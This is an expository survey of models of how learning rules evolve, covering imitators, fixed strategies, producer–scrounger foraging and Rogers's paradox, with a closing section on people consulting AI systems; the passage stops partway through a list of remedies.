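Moyano and Sánchez first had every agent play every other agent in a population of imitators and replicator-rule agents. Defectors always earned more, so cooperators switched to defection and adopted the rule of whichever defector they copied. Cooperation vanished, and the shares of the two rules ended where they had started. This happened because a rule spread or shrank only with the strategy of its carriers, and the defectors carried both rules in the original proportions.

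On a square grid of 10,000 agents, each playing its four neighbours, the rules did matter. In one simulation, 12% of the agents began as imitators and the rest used the Moran rule. When agents kept their rules for life, cooperation died out within about 300 generations. When they copied rules along with strategies, the imitators replaced all the Moran agents and about three quarters of the population ended up cooperating. But across most payoffs and starting mixtures, the replicator rule came to dominate, and cooperation was usually lower than among imitators alone.

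Moyano and Sánchez suspected that the replicator rule won because its users rarely copied others and so rarely gave up the rule. To test this, they let Moran agents update only once every 100 generations, and these agents drove the replicator rule towards extinction. Updating once every ten generations was not slow enough to do this. Slowness did not explain everything, though, because ordinary imitators survived alongside imitators that updated 100 times less often.

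Nobody could have predicted these results from a payoff table. In the two-level model, a learning rule spreads because of what its users earn with it over a lifetime. When agents copy rule and strategy together, a rule can also spread because its users keep it, even if it doesn't increase their earnings.

### Who meets whom, and for how long

In the copying example, partners stay together for T rounds. Suppose instead that agents meet a new random partner every round and that a learner copies the move its previous partner made. In the first round all learners cooperate. In the second, a learner cooperates only if its first partner was a learner, which has probability x, and in round t + 1 it cooperates with probability xᵗ. Learners and defectors meet the same mix of moves, so they receive the same benefits, and learners earn less by the cost of their own cooperation. Defectors therefore take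 over any mixed population, however long the lifetime.

This case also needs step 6, because how a learner treats its current partner depends on whom it met before, and therefore on the shares of the types. What learners earn against defectors changes with those shares, so it can't be given as a single number.

Brief encounters can also help cooperation. McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021), in *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, simulated 1,000 selfish learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. After each encounter, every agent adjusted its strategy slightly in the direction that would have raised its own payoff against that partner. Mutual cooperation gave each player a payoff of 3 per round, and mutual defection gave 1. When the agents learned in lasting pairs, their average payoff fell to slightly above 1. When they met a random partner for each learning step, the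 average fell at first but then rose to 3, and everyone cooperated.

A simpler version of the model, in which strategies depend only on the partner's last move, shows why. Most agents shift towards defection early on, but a few still reward cooperation and punish defection. Once defection is common, these agents gain by becoming somewhat more cooperative and forgiving. Selfish learners that meet them learn that cooperating gives them a higher payoff, and they carry this habit to their next partners.

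A brief encounter in this model still lasts about 10,000 rounds, long enough for rewards and punishments to work, whereas a partner in the copying example leaves after one round. So it matters whether an encounter is brief compared with the time needed to learn or the time needed to reciprocate.

The benefit of changing partners also depends on the game and the starting strategies. In the battle of the sexes, where two partners do best by choosing different actions, lasting pairs settled into complementary roles and came close to the highest average payoff, which agents who kept changing partners could not do. If all the agents in the prisoner's dilemma began by always defecting, no amount of mixing would get them to cooperate. All the agents used the same learning rule, so the simulations do not show whether another rule could invade.

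Agents may also interact only with neighbours on a network. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* applies a correction by Hisashi Ohtsuki and Martin Nowak for populations in which every agent has k neighbours and payoffs affect reproduction only slightly. If agents die at random and their neighbours compete to fill the gap, the correction for types 1 and 2 is

h = [(k + 1)(a₁₁ − a₂₂) + a₁₂ − a₂₁]/[(k + 1)(k − 2)].

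Adding h to a₁₂ and subtracting it from a₂₁ allows the ordinary replicator equation to be used. For copying learners with eleven rounds and four neighbours, h is 0.47. This raises a learner's payoff against a defector from −0.09 to 0.38, so learners can invade from a tiny share. Three rounds are enough for this, and with two rounds learners spread once they exceed 30% of the population. Clustering helps learners because they meet one another more often.

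### Finite populations

In the replicator equation, a single copying learner never takes over a large, freely mixing population of defectors, because its share is below the threshold. In a finite population, it may pass the threshold by luck. The fixation probability is the chance that one newcomer's descendants eventually make up the whole population. Selection favours a type if this probability exceeds 1/N, the fixation probability of a newcomer with no advantage in a population of N agents.

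The Moran process is the standard model. At each step one agent reproduces, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random agent. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, describe a version in which fitness is exp(βπ), where π is the agent's average payoff and β is the strength of selection. For one learner among N − 1 defectors, the fixation probability is

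ρ = 1/[1 + Σⱼ Πᵢ₌₁ʲ exp(β(π_D − π_L))],

where j runs from 1 to N − 1, and π_D and π_L are the payoffs of a defector and a learner when there are i learners. In the copying example, π_L − π_D = [(i − 1) − (N + i)/T]/(N − 1). With N = 20 and β = 1, the neutral benchmark is 5%, and the formula gives the following results.

| Rounds | One learner replaces 19 defectors | One defector replaces 19 learners |
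|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 11 | 9.9% | 0.02% |

Selection opposes both newcomers when T is 3 but favours the learner when T is 11, giving it twice the neutral chance of taking over the population. The replicator equation nevertheless classifies both cases as bistable. A learner needs only three or four others like it before selection favours it, and that many can often arise by chance.

Learners that take over a population can still be replaced. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* calculates that a single Tit For Tat player among 99 defectors takes over with probability 0.013, slightly above the 0.01 expected for a neutral mutant. But players in this model make occasional mistakes, which lead two Tit For Tat players into long runs of retaliation. Unconditional cooperators avoid this retaliation and replace the Tit For Tat players, and defectors then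 replace the cooperators. García and Traulsen point out that the same cycle can start without mistakes. Unconditional cooperators and Tit For Tat players then earn the same from each other, so their shares drift at random until cooperators are common enough for defectors to invade.

A modeller who leaves out unconditional cooperators in step 1 would miss this cycle. García and Traulsen therefore recommend starting with every strategy of a given complexity. In their simulations, starting with only Tit For Tat, unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection gave an overestimate of cooperation compared with starting with all strategies that respond to the partner's last move.

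The replicator equation approximates the Moran process, but the approximation can be poor even when the population is large. *Coevolutionary Dynamics* shows that different replacement procedures lead to different versions of the equation. *Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics* (2025) finds a weaker link between the equation and finite-population models than one might expect. It identifies which of the equation's rest points correspond to states where a large finite population lingers before one type takes over.

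### Errors in the table

The payoff table in the copying example is exact. For most learning rules, modellers have to estimate the table by simulating many pairs and averaging the results, which introduces sampling error. Tuyls and colleagues proved that if every estimated entry is within ε of its true value, then at any Nash equilibrium of the estimated table, no player could gain more than 2ε in the real game by switching.

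They also worked out how many samples this takes. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the number of samples needed for each of k payoffs, to keep every error below ε with probability 1 − δ, is

n = ln(2/[1 − (1 − δ)^(1/k)])/(2ε²).

Halving the error takes four times as many samples. In the poker example, each player had three strategies, which gave 18 payoffs to estimate, and each estimate used 100 samples. Because payoffs ranged from −13 to 13, guaranteeing errors below 0.05 with 95% confidence would have required 886,000 samples per payoff. For three versions of AlphaGo, with between 63 and 133 games per pairing, errors in the win rate were guaranteed to be below 0.15 with a probability of only 0.78.

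Suppose a learning rule had the same average payoffs as the copying learner at T = 11, but its payoffs varied randomly between pairs. A rare learner can invade if it earns more than 0 against a defector, and here the true value is −0.09. To estimate all four payoff entries to within 0.045, half the distance from that value to 0, with 95% confidence and payoffs between −1 and 2, a modeller would need about 11,000 pairs per entry. This number allows for the worst case, so fewer often suffice. Even if the estimates guarantee an approximately correct equilibrium, they can still get the direction of selection wrong. When two types earn nearly the same, a small error can make a type that would die out appear to invade.

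Running more simulations does not remove every kind of uncertainty, because the payoffs themselves may fluctuate. For instance, a predator's success may depend on how much prey there is that year. *Evolutionary dynamics with random payoff matrices* (2024) surveys such models and reports that their dynamics can differ significantly from those with fixed payoffs.

### Traits that vary continuously

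A payoff table needs a finite list of types, whereas a learner's step size or exploration temperature can take any value in a range. Modellers then test whether a rare agent with a slightly different value would earn more than the agents around it. Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2025), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, write Π_x(y) for the average payoff of a learner with trait y against a learner with trait x. The invasion fitness of y in a population of x is

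s_x(y) = Π_x(y) − Π_x(x).

The newcomer can invade if this number is positive. With only two types, invasion fitness is the quantity that the first section called α.

The copying learner can have a continuous trait too. Let y be its probability of cooperating in the first round, after which it copies as before. If two such learners start with the same move, they repeat it forever. If they start with different moves, they swap moves every round, and each earns an average of 1/2 per round over an even number of rounds. So Π_x(y) = (x + y)/2, and s_x(y) = (y − x)/2. Newcomers that are more likely to start by cooperating always invade, and the population evolves towards always cooperating in the first round. In a game of only one round, s_x(y) = x − y, and selection favors a lower probability of cooperating.

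The selection gradient is the slope of s_x(y) with respect to y at y = x. It is 1/2 in the repeated game and −1 in the single round. In other games the gradient can be zero at some trait value, called a singular point. If the trait is the probability of playing Hawk in the hawk-dove game, s_x(y) = (y − x)(1 − 2x), so the gradient is 1 − 2x and the singular point is one half. Populations move towards it from either side, because the gradient is positive below one half and negative above.

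The shape of s_x(y) at a singular point determines what happens there. If the resident's trait gives the highest payoff, no similar newcomer can invade. If it gives the lowest, newcomers on both sides can invade, and the population may split into two groups that evolve apart, a process biologists call evolutionary branching. In hawk-dove the curve is flat, so every newcomer ties with the residents, and the half-and-half mixture is stable only because it meets the second condition for evolutionary stability.

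Couto and colleagues use this method to study how noisy a learner should be, and find that selection does not always favour more precise learning. The method assumes an infinite population and small, rare mutations, so that each mutant type takes over or disappears before the next arrives. The model therefore has three timescales, with learning faster than selection and selection faster than mutation. Near a branching point, modellers can no longer assume that everyone has the same trait and have to follow several groups at once.

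## Learners against agents with fixed behaviour

Learners can fail to replace agents with fixed behaviour, even though they can adjust to whoever they meet. In *The Stability of Strategic Plasticity*, Smead and Zollman (2009) model a learner that always ends up with the best reply to its partner. Its only disadvantage is a fixed loss of payoff, which could represent the energy that a larger brain uses. A population made up only of these learners is not stable in any game with two strategies.

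### A learner that finds the best reply

In the model, agents meet at random and each pair plays the same game many times. Fixed types always use one strategy. A learner observes its partner's moves and settles on the best reply. The game lasts long enough that the moves made while learning don't matter, but a learner pays a cost c, which is smaller than the difference between any two payoffs in the game. Three rules fill in the payoff table between types:

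- A learner that meets a fixed type earns what the best reply to that type earns, minus c.
- A fixed type that meets a learner earns what its strategy earns against the best reply to it.
- Two learners reach a Nash equilibrium. If its two roles pay differently, each learner is equally likely to end up in either, and both pay c.

If everyone is a learner, their average payoff is lower than that of the better-paid role in the game's best equilibrium, if only because learning reduces it by c. A fixed type that always plays that role's strategy earns the role's full payoff, because every learner plays the equilibrium reply. It doesn't lose c, so it invades. The argument can fail only if a mixed equilibrium is better for both players than any other, which never happens in a symmetric game with two strategies.

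In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the best reply to everything, so a learner ends up defecting against everyone and earns c less than a fixed defector in every meeting. The copying learner of the previous section could spread in this game because it rewards cooperation and does well when it meets another copier. Smead and Zollman's learners look for the best reply to a single round, so they defect against each other.

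In coordination games such as the stag hunt, learners often spread before they disappear. Suppose the payoffs are those from the first section, learning has a cost of 0.1, and learners hunt stag with each other. If h is the share of hare hunters, a hare hunter earns 3, a stag hunter 4(1 − h) and a learner 3.9 − h. In a population that starts with 50% hare hunters, 30% stag hunters and 20% learners, these payoffs are 3, 2 and 3.4, so learners grow fastest. Hare hunters die out because learners always find enough partners willing to hunt stag. Without the learners, stag hunters would have been too few to survive. But once fewer than one agent in thirty hunts hare, stag hunters earn more than learners because they don't bear the cost of learning, so the learners die out too and only stag hunters remain.

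Smead and Zollman prove that learners cannot coexist stably with any strategy that is a best reply to itself. A stable mixture would have to do better against that strategy than the strategy does against itself. No agent can do that, because the strategy is already a best reply to itself, and c also lowers the learners' payoff. In their simulations, learners increase at first from most starting points in all three classes of two-strategy game, but fixed types then gain on them. The later replacement of learned behaviour by innate behaviour is one part of the Baldwin effect.

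### Hawks, Doves and learners

In hawk-dove, neither strategy is a best reply to itself, and learners can persist. The table below shows the payoffs between types, using the earlier game payoffs and a cost of 0.1.

| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove | Against a learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Dove | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Learner | 0.9 | 2.9 | 1.9 |

In the half-and-half population of Hawks and Doves, everyone earns 1.5. A rare learner plays Dove against Hawks and Hawk against Doves, and earns 1.9. Learners therefore invade, at the expense of the Doves. A Dove earns 2 from another Dove but 1 from a learner, whereas a Hawk earns 3 from a Dove or a learner, because learners play Dove against it.

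Once the Doves have gone, a population with a share h of Hawks is at rest when Hawks and learners earn the same:

3(1 − h) = 0.9h + 1.9(1 − h).

The solution is h = 0.55, so the population settles at 55% Hawks and 45% learners. Everyone earns 1.35, less than the 1.5 they earned before learning arose. Doves cannot return, because a Dove in this population would earn only 1.

For any small learning cost c, the share of Hawks is (1 + c)/2 and the average payoff is 1.5(1 − c). If learning had no cost, half the population would be Hawks and half learners, and the average payoff would still be 1.5. A cost of 0.1 lowers the average payoff by 0.15. Of this loss, 0.045 is the learning cost, which falls on the 45% of agents who are learners. The other 0.105 comes from the larger share of Hawks, which raises the proportion of encounters between two Hawks from 25% to about 30%.

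Learners do badly against a partner that never changes because it forces them to adapt. *Learning, exploitation and bias in games* (2021) shows that an agent in a larger group can use the same weakness to steer several learners at once.

### Exceptions

If an agent plays Hawk half the time, Hawk and Dove are equally good replies to it, so the model has to specify how a learner that looks for the best reply chooses between them. If the learner picks at random, the agent earns 0.95 in the settled population of Hawks and learners, so it cannot invade. It could invade only if learners played Dove against it about 95% of the time.

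The choice of fixed behaviour matters more in rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The only equilibrium is for both players to randomise evenly, so learners earn −c against each other. An agent that always plays Rock earns −1 against a learner and cannot invade, but an agent that randomises evenly earns 0 and can invade.

Smead and Zollman did find a version in which learners are stable. If Paper earns 2 for beating Rock, the equilibrium mixture is a quarter Rock, a third Paper and five twelfths Scissors, and learners earn 1/12 − c from each other. Against an agent that always mixes in these proportions, all replies are equally good for a learner. If learners always reply with Scissors, the mixing agent earns −1/12 and fails to invade. But this requires learners to choose the reply that hurts their partner most whenever they are indifferent. If they choose at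 random instead, the mixing agent invades.

Learning can also lower the partner's payoff, for example when a learner tries out bad moves. Smead and Zollman show that this can make learners stable, but only if a fixed agent in a population of learners loses at least as much payoff as the learners do. They test this by dropping the fixed penalty for learning and letting learners play the wrong move in a fraction ε of rounds, with ε below one half. Among two-strategy games, learners can then be stable only in some coordination games.

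In the example, two agents who both choose A earn 2 each, and two who both choose B earn 1 each. If their choices differ, the one who chose B earns almost 2 and the other earns nothing. With errors in 10% of rounds, learners who aim for A earn 1.81 against each other, while a fixed A player earns 1.80 against them and a fixed B player earns 1.10. The learners' tiny advantage over the fixed A player comes from rounds in which both learners err and so still match. Playing B by mistake against A barely lowers their payoff.

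The stag hunt used here does not qualify. By the same calculation, learners resist stag hunters only if they err in more than a quarter of rounds and hare hunters only if they err in less than a quarter, so no error rate lets them resist both. Smead and Zollman also describe a prisoner's dilemma, outside these assumptions, in which learners that make errors are stable, but a very small fixed cost removes this stability.

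### Replying to the last generation

Smead and Zollman's learners adapt to each partner separately. *On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior* (Dekel and Scotchmer, 1992) considers agents that inherit a rule for replying to the population as a whole. It begins with only fixed types, which play rock-paper-scissors with an additional strategy D. Among rock, paper and scissors, a win gives 2.35, a tie 1 and a loss 0. D gets 1.1 against each of these three and 0 against itself, and each of the three gets 0.1 against D.

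D is never the best reply, because in any population at least one of the other three strategies earns more. An agent that picked one of those three at random would average 3.35/3, or about 1.117, against each of them and 0.1 against D, which is more than D earns in either case. Dekel and Scotchmer nevertheless proved that D survives selection from one generation to the next, unless the other three strategies start with exactly equal shares.

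This happens because a type grows if its payoff is above average, even if another type's is higher. In this game the shares of the three ordinary strategies spiral outwards over the generations, until at most two of them are common. If one of those has share a and the other 1 − a, the average payoff is 1 + 0.35a(1 − a), which is at most 1.0875. D earns 1.1, so it grows. The strategy that would outearn D by the most is too rare at that moment to raise the average much.

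The result depends on two assumptions, one of which is that generations are separate. Larry Samuelson and Jianbo Zhang showed that D dies out if the replicator equation runs in continuous time. In this game, if a, b, c and d are the four strategies' shares, the logarithm of d/(abc)^(1/3) changes at a rate equal to D's payoff minus the average payoff of the other three strategies. That difference is at most −1/60, so the ratio shrinks to zero, and so does d. With separate generations, shares are multiplied by payoffs, and the geometric mean of the three payoffs replaces their ordinary average. The geometric mean is close to zero when one strategy makes up most of the population, which gives D a chance to survive. Antonio Cabrales and Joel Sobel found conditions under which selection between generations also eliminates strategies like D.

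Dekel and Scotchmer themselves showed that D also dies out if agents can inherit mixed strategies. Some agents then randomise among the three ordinary strategies in nearly equal proportions, and they leave more offspring than D players in every generation.

Dekel and Scotchmer let some agents inherit D and others inherit the rule "play the best reply to the previous generation". If half the population follows this rule and they all currently play the same strategy, a D player earns 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.55. A rule follower also earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. In the next generation, all the rule followers switch to the strategy that beats their previous one, and the payoffs are the same again.

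When a share x of the population follows the rule, rule followers earn 0.1 − 0.2x more than D players. As in hawk-dove, each type earns more than the other when it is in the minority, so the population returns to half and half after any disturbance. If everyone followed the rule, each would earn 1, but D players could invade because they would earn 1.1. Shortening the time between generations does not drive D players out.

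These optimisers are naive, since they do not expect others to respond to the same information in the same way. They all switch together, so they always tie with each other and never win. An agent that randomised among the three ordinary strategies would earn 0.61 in the half-and-half population. Dekel and Scotchmer therefore show that one plausible learning rule fails to remove a bad strategy, but other rules might remove it.

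### Producers and scroungers

Biologists have run a similar contest in a foraging game, in which producers search for food and scroungers join producers who have found some. In a 1991 model by Vickery and colleagues, described in *Personality Traits and Producer Behavior*, the two tactics do equally well when the share of producers is a/F + 1/G. Here F is the number of items in a patch, a is the number the finder eats before others arrive, and G is the group size.

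For instance, if ten birds feed on patches of 20 seeds and the finder of each patch eats ten before the others arrive, the formula gives six producers and four scroungers. If each producer finds one patch, it eats ten seeds and shares the other ten with the four scroungers, for a total of 12. Each scrounger gets two seeds from each of the six patches, which is also 12. With eight producers and two scroungers, a producer would get about 13 seeds and a scrounger about 27, so a producer that could switch to scrounging would eat more.

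Dubois, Morand-Ferron and Giraldeau (2010), in *Learning in a game context*, introduced a learner into a population of birds that produced and scrounged with fixed probabilities. The learner could choose the tactic that suited local conditions. Learners spread at first, but they were always a minority in the stable population. This result did not depend on the starting mix, the population size, or how fast the environment changed.

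The seed example shows why some learners keep more from evolving. Suppose the group has five fixed producers, two fixed scroungers and three learners. If one learner produces and two scrounge, everyone gets 12 seeds. A fixed bird would then gain nothing from being able to learn, because the learners have already corrected the imbalance. If learning had any drawback, a learner would do slightly worse than a fixed bird until something upset the balance again.

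In *Evolution of learned strategy choice in a frequency-dependent game*, Katsnelson, Motro and colleagues (2012) reached the opposite conclusion by simulating the same game. They tested two general learning rules, and learning spread to the whole population when the environment changed enough or when individuals differed physically, so that searching might suit one bird and scrounging another. With physical differences, learning succeeded even in stable environments, because no single inherited tactic suited every bird but each could learn its own. When neither condition held, fixed tactics tended to win, because the game kept changing which tactic a learner should aim for.

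Afshar (2015), in *Decision Making by Learning Rules in a Frequency Dependent Task*, traced the disagreement to several assumptions:

- The learners of Dubois and colleagues know at once, and at no cost, what each tactic pays. Those of Katsnelson and colleagues have to discover it through an explicit learning rule.
- Katsnelson and colleagues compared learners with agents that always used a single tactic, or with agents that randomised, but never with both together.
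- Their randomising agents always scrounged half the time and could not evolve any other proportion.
- Their learners could have only three settings for how quickly old experience fades.

All-knowing learners probably also weaken the case for more learning. They respond to a change immediately, so fixed agents never face unequal payoffs for long. If learners need time to detect the change, payoffs stay unequal for a while, and other learners can benefit.

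To test this, Afshar simulated groups of 10, 40 and 90 agents in which fixed-tactic agents, randomisers and learners competed. The learners updated their estimate of each tactic's payoff by a fraction of the error, as in Q-learning. The randomisers' probabilities and the learners' settings could evolve. After each lifetime of 500 steps, the 10% of agents with the least food died, and others replaced them in proportion to their success. In an unchanging environment, groups of 90 had only 3% to 5% learners after 500 generations. Nearly all the rest were fixed-tactic agents, and the few randomisers had evolved to scrounge almost always or almost never.

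Afshar then varied the amount of food in each patch, either at random from one generation to the next or in three stages within every lifetime. The table gives the percentage of learners in groups of 90, averaged over the last 100 generations of 20 simulations.

| Change between generations | No change within a lifetime | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 8 | 9 | 32 |
| 25% | 5 | 7 | 8 | 38 |
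| 50% | 13 | 20 | 27 | 54 |
| 75% | 53 | 57 | 62 | 70 |

Learners became a majority in only five of the sixteen environments and never took over completely. This fits what Dubois and colleagues found, that learning doesn't spread to everyone, and what Katsnelson and colleagues found, that change favours learning. But Afshar changed several assumptions at once, so the simulations don't show which matters most. They also left out the physical differences between individuals that helped learning in the earlier study.

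The proportion of scrounging was about the same whichever types were present. In groups of 90 without environmental change, it was 58% with only single-tactic agents, 60% with only randomisers and 60% with only learners. An observer therefore could not tell from the frequency of scrounging alone whether a flock's members had learned to scrounge.

Learners can also help fixed agents. *Co-existence of learners and stayers maintains the advantage of social foraging* (Eliassen, Jørgensen and Giske, 2006) models animals that feed most efficiently in groups of medium size. While learners are rare or moderately common, they move between feeding places until groups reach the best size, which benefits the animals that stay put. When learners dominate, group sizes fluctuate, learners eat less and the stayers do best.

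### Changing environments

Change in which action is better can favour learning even without a game. Suppose a type's numbers double each generation if it uses the better of two actions and stay the same if it uses the other. A learner finds the better action, but learning reduces its growth factor by 0.1, to 1.9. If the same action is always better, a fixed type that uses it grows faster than the learners. If the better action changes at random and each is better half the time, a fixed type's average growth factor is the square root of 2, or 1.41, so the learners grow faster. Learners outgrow a fixed type whenever its action is the worse one in more than about 7% of generations.

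Learning is also useless when the environment changes too fast, because what an agent has learned is out of date before it can use it. The usual view is therefore that learning requires an environment that changes between generations but is predictable within a lifetime. Afshar's table partly supports this. A 75% change between generations alone gave 53% learners, whereas a 75% change within each lifetime alone gave 32%. In the second case, every generation went through the same three stages, so a fixed tactic that did well over the parents' whole lifetime also did well for their offspring.

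Dridi and Lehmann (2015), in *Environmental complexity favors the evolution of learning*, found that learning can evolve without environmental change between generations. Their agent faces Nₛ different situations and has m memory slots, which can hold innate or learned responses. An innate response is always correct and gives a payoff of π_C, but it covers only one situation. A learning slot can hold a response to whatever situation the agent has just met, with a lower payoff of π_L. In unfamiliar situations the agent guesses, with a still lower average payoff of π_U.

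Situations come in blocks of N_b. The agent meets situations from one block until a new block replaces it, which happens with probability γ per step. The chance of meeting the same situation twice in a row is then P = γ/Nₛ + (1 − γ)/N_b, and agents with one learning slot can invade a population with only innate responses if

P(Nₛ − m + 1)(π_L − π_U) > π_C − π_U.

The left side is the total gain from learning across all situations for which the agent has no innate response. The right side is the loss from giving up one innate response. In an example with 150 situations, 20 slots and blocks that last 12 steps on average, the payoff is 10 for a correct innate response, 5.5 for a learned one and 1 for a guess. If each block contains 10 situations, the left side is about 54 and the right side is 9, so learning invades. If one block contains all 150 situations, the left side falls to about 4 and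 learning does not invade, because the agent rarely meets a situation again before forgetting it.

Learners have the advantage because there are more situations to deal with than inherited responses could cover, even if every generation faces the same ones. But Dridi and Lehmann's agents do not play against each other, so learners in their model do not change the benefit of learning, whereas learners among Hawks or scroungers do.

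Novelty can also favour learning among agents that do play against each other. Robalino and Robson (2014), in *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication*, model a world in which players keep meeting new strategic situations. Some agents can learn what other players prefer and use this to predict what those players will do in games that nobody has played before. Less sophisticated agents cannot apply what they have learned to new games. The agents who learn preferences have a clear advantage, even if the ability itself slightly lowers their fitness. In Smead and Zollman's model, by contrast, the game never changes, so a fixed type that suits it does not need to learn. Smead and Zollman conclude that the variety of partners an agent meets is not enough to explain why learning evolved, and that the explanation needs a source of change outside the population, such as payoffs that shift over time.

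## Independent learners and imitators in one population

*Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (Rogers, 1988) models selection between independent learners, who find things out for themselves, and imitators, who copy others. Imitators spread at first because they avoid the fitness loss that comes with learning, but the population's average fitness ends up exactly the same as it was without them.

### Rogers's model

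Rogers, an anthropologist, invented a species called the snerdwump, which lives in a changing environment. In each generation, independent learners give up some fitness to find the behaviour that suits the current environment, and they always succeed. Imitators avoid this loss by copying a random member of the previous generation. Offspring inherit their parents' way of learning, so selection acts on these two types.

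Suppose that correct behaviour has a payoff of 1, outdated behaviour has a payoff of 0, finding out the correct behaviour reduces the payoff by 0.4, and the environment changes with probability 0.1 per generation. An independent learner then always gets 0.6. An imitator is correct if the agent it copied was correct and the environment has not changed since. If q is the share of agents that behave correctly, an imitator therefore gets 0.9q on average.

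Let p be the share of imitators. All the independent learners are correct, and so is a fraction 0.9q of the imitators, so q settles where q = (1 − p) + 0.9pq. Solving for q gives an imitator's payoff of

0.9(1 − p)/(1 − 0.9p).

| Share of imitators | Imitator's payoff | Independent learner's payoff | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
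| 83% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 95% | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.32 |

When imitators are rare, they nearly always copy independent learners, whose information is only one generation old. As imitators spread, they increasingly copy other imitators, whose information may have passed through many generations. If everyone imitated, nobody would notice a change in the environment, and the payoff from imitating would fall to zero.

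The replicator equation for this example is

p′ = p(1 − p)[0.9(1 − p)/(1 − 0.9p) − 0.6].

The bracket is positive when p is below 5/6 and negative when it is above, so the population settles at about 83% imitators. For a cost c and a probability of change u, the share of imitators settles at 1 − u(1 − c)/[c(1 − u)]. Imitators can invade only if u is smaller than c, because a rare imitator earns 1 − u and an independent learner earns 1 − c.

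Rogers's version has two possible environments, each equally likely after a disturbance, so outdated behaviour is worth nothing on average rather than in every case. The formulas are the same. Rogers also assumes that copying and selection happen on separate timescales. *Model 18*, a tutorial with simulations of 10,000 agents, drops this assumption. The share of imitators then keeps fluctuating, because independent learners do better just after the environment changes and imitators do better once correct behaviour has spread again.

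### The paradox

In Rogers's model, easy copying helps only the first imitators. Independent learners have a fitness of 0.6 regardless of what others do. At a stable mixture both types have the same fitness, so the population average is also 0.6. This would surprise most people, since learning from others is the basis of human culture.

Only two thirds of agents in the mixed population behave correctly, whereas all of them did before imitators arrived, so the average benefit has fallen from 1 to 0.67. Learning now reduces the average payoff by 0.07 instead of 0.4, because only one agent in six still learns independently. These changes cancel, so the average payoff is still 0.6.

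A more stable environment raises the share of imitators but not the average payoff. If the probability of change were 0.01, the population would settle at 98.5% imitators and still earn 0.6 on average. Imitators would take over and everyone would earn 1 only if the environment never changed, but then a fixed type with the right behaviour would do equally well.

The average payoff is highest, at 0.71, when 56% of the population are imitators. Selection still favors imitators at that point, because an imitator earns 0.8 and an independent learner earns 0.6. Imitators use information from independent learners without gathering it themselves, much as scroungers eat food that producers find.

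Rogers acknowledged that selection was already known to lower a population's average payoff, or leave it unchanged, when a type does worse as it spreads. He was arguing against the claim that culture must benefit its bearers because natural selection produced the capacity for it. He concluded that if human culture is useful, the reason must be something his model leaves out.

### Choosing and checking what to copy

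Rogers himself listed four things his model omits. In it, successful individuals are no more likely than others to be copied, imitators don't prefer useful behaviour, nobody improves what they copy, and nobody chooses how to learn based on the quality of the available information.

Checking removes the paradox most directly. In 2007, Magnus Enquist, Kimmo Eriksson and Stefano Ghirlanda proposed a type that copies first and learns independently only if the copied behaviour turns out to be wrong. If checking is free in the worked example and everyone checks, everyone ends up correct, so a copy is wrong only when the environment has just changed. The average payoff is then 1 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.96. In the simulations of *Model 18*, agents of this type replaced nearly all the others.

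Checking usually costs something. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) shows that checkers can displace independent learners if the cost of a check is below c(1 − c), which is 0.24 in the example. With a cost of 0.1, the population settles at 56% checkers and 44% imitators, and everyone earns 0.83. Imitators still depend on other people's efforts, but the checkers they copy have a higher payoff than independent learners did. If a check costs 0.24 or more, the population returns to Rogers's mixture and a payoff of 0.6.

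Choosing whom to copy can also help. If imitators could always find someone who behaved correctly in the previous generation, they would earn 0.9 as long as any independent learners remained. They would keep spreading, and the average payoff would approach 0.9. In a finite population, however, the last independent learner would eventually disappear, and after the next change there would be nobody behaving correctly to copy.

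Jost and Li (2013), in *Group level effects of social versus individual learning*, compared ten copying rules in a bargaining game between buyers and sellers. A deal takes place if the buyer offers at least what the seller asks, and the even split is 25 out of 50. When half the sellers began as imitators who copied their highest-paid neighbour, and all the buyers were independent learners, offers settled at 27, in the sellers' favour. When the roles were reversed, buyers gained similarly. Copying the highest-paid neighbour was the best of the ten rules, and copying a random member of one's own population ranked seventh. The sellers' gain came at the buyers' expense, so the result does not show that imitation raises the average payoff of everyone.

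Differences between agents can also remove the paradox. Le points out that it holds exactly only if everyone has the same cost of learning. If costs differ, agents with low costs keep learning and earn what they earned before, while those with high costs gain by copying.

### Agents that can copy only some strategies

Rogers's imitators can adopt any behaviour they see. Chatterjee, Zufferey and Nowak (2012), in *Evolutionary game dynamics in populations with different learners*, study agents that learn from one another but differ in their search spaces, the sets of strategies they can learn. For instance, one agent could learn only unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection, while another could also learn Tit For Tat. An agent's genes determine its search space, which stays the same while strategies spread by learning.

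In their example of direct reciprocity (cooperation between partners who meet repeatedly), cooperation evolves only when the ratio of benefit to cost is intermediate. Both small and large ratios favour defection. This is surprising because a larger benefit usually lowers the share of the population that must play Tit For Tat before it can spread among defectors.

A population of different learners can reach an outcome that one would not predict from a population of identical learners, as in Golman's mixtures of update rules. The result concerns which strategies spread among given kinds of learner, and because search spaces do not change in this model, it doesn't show which search space selection would favour.

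### People who consult AI systems

People who ask an AI system instead of finding something out themselves resemble Rogers's imitators. The system has learned largely from what people wrote. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) adds such a system to a simulation of 1,000 agents. After every step, the system's chance of answering correctly becomes equal to the share of agents who behaved correctly.

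The average level of correct behaviour was 0.58 with or without the AI system. A system that reflects the whole population is as likely to be right as a randomly chosen person, so consulting it is equivalent to Rogers's random copying. Making the system easier to consult than other people, or a more reliable source, did not change the average.

Collins and colleagues then tested several remedies:

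- **Limiting use.** They made the system unavailable whenever people could expect to do better alone. People relied on it much less, but the average stayed the same.
- **Overriding answers.** When people could reject a wrong answer and learn for themselves, the average rose, though by less in a rapidly changing world.
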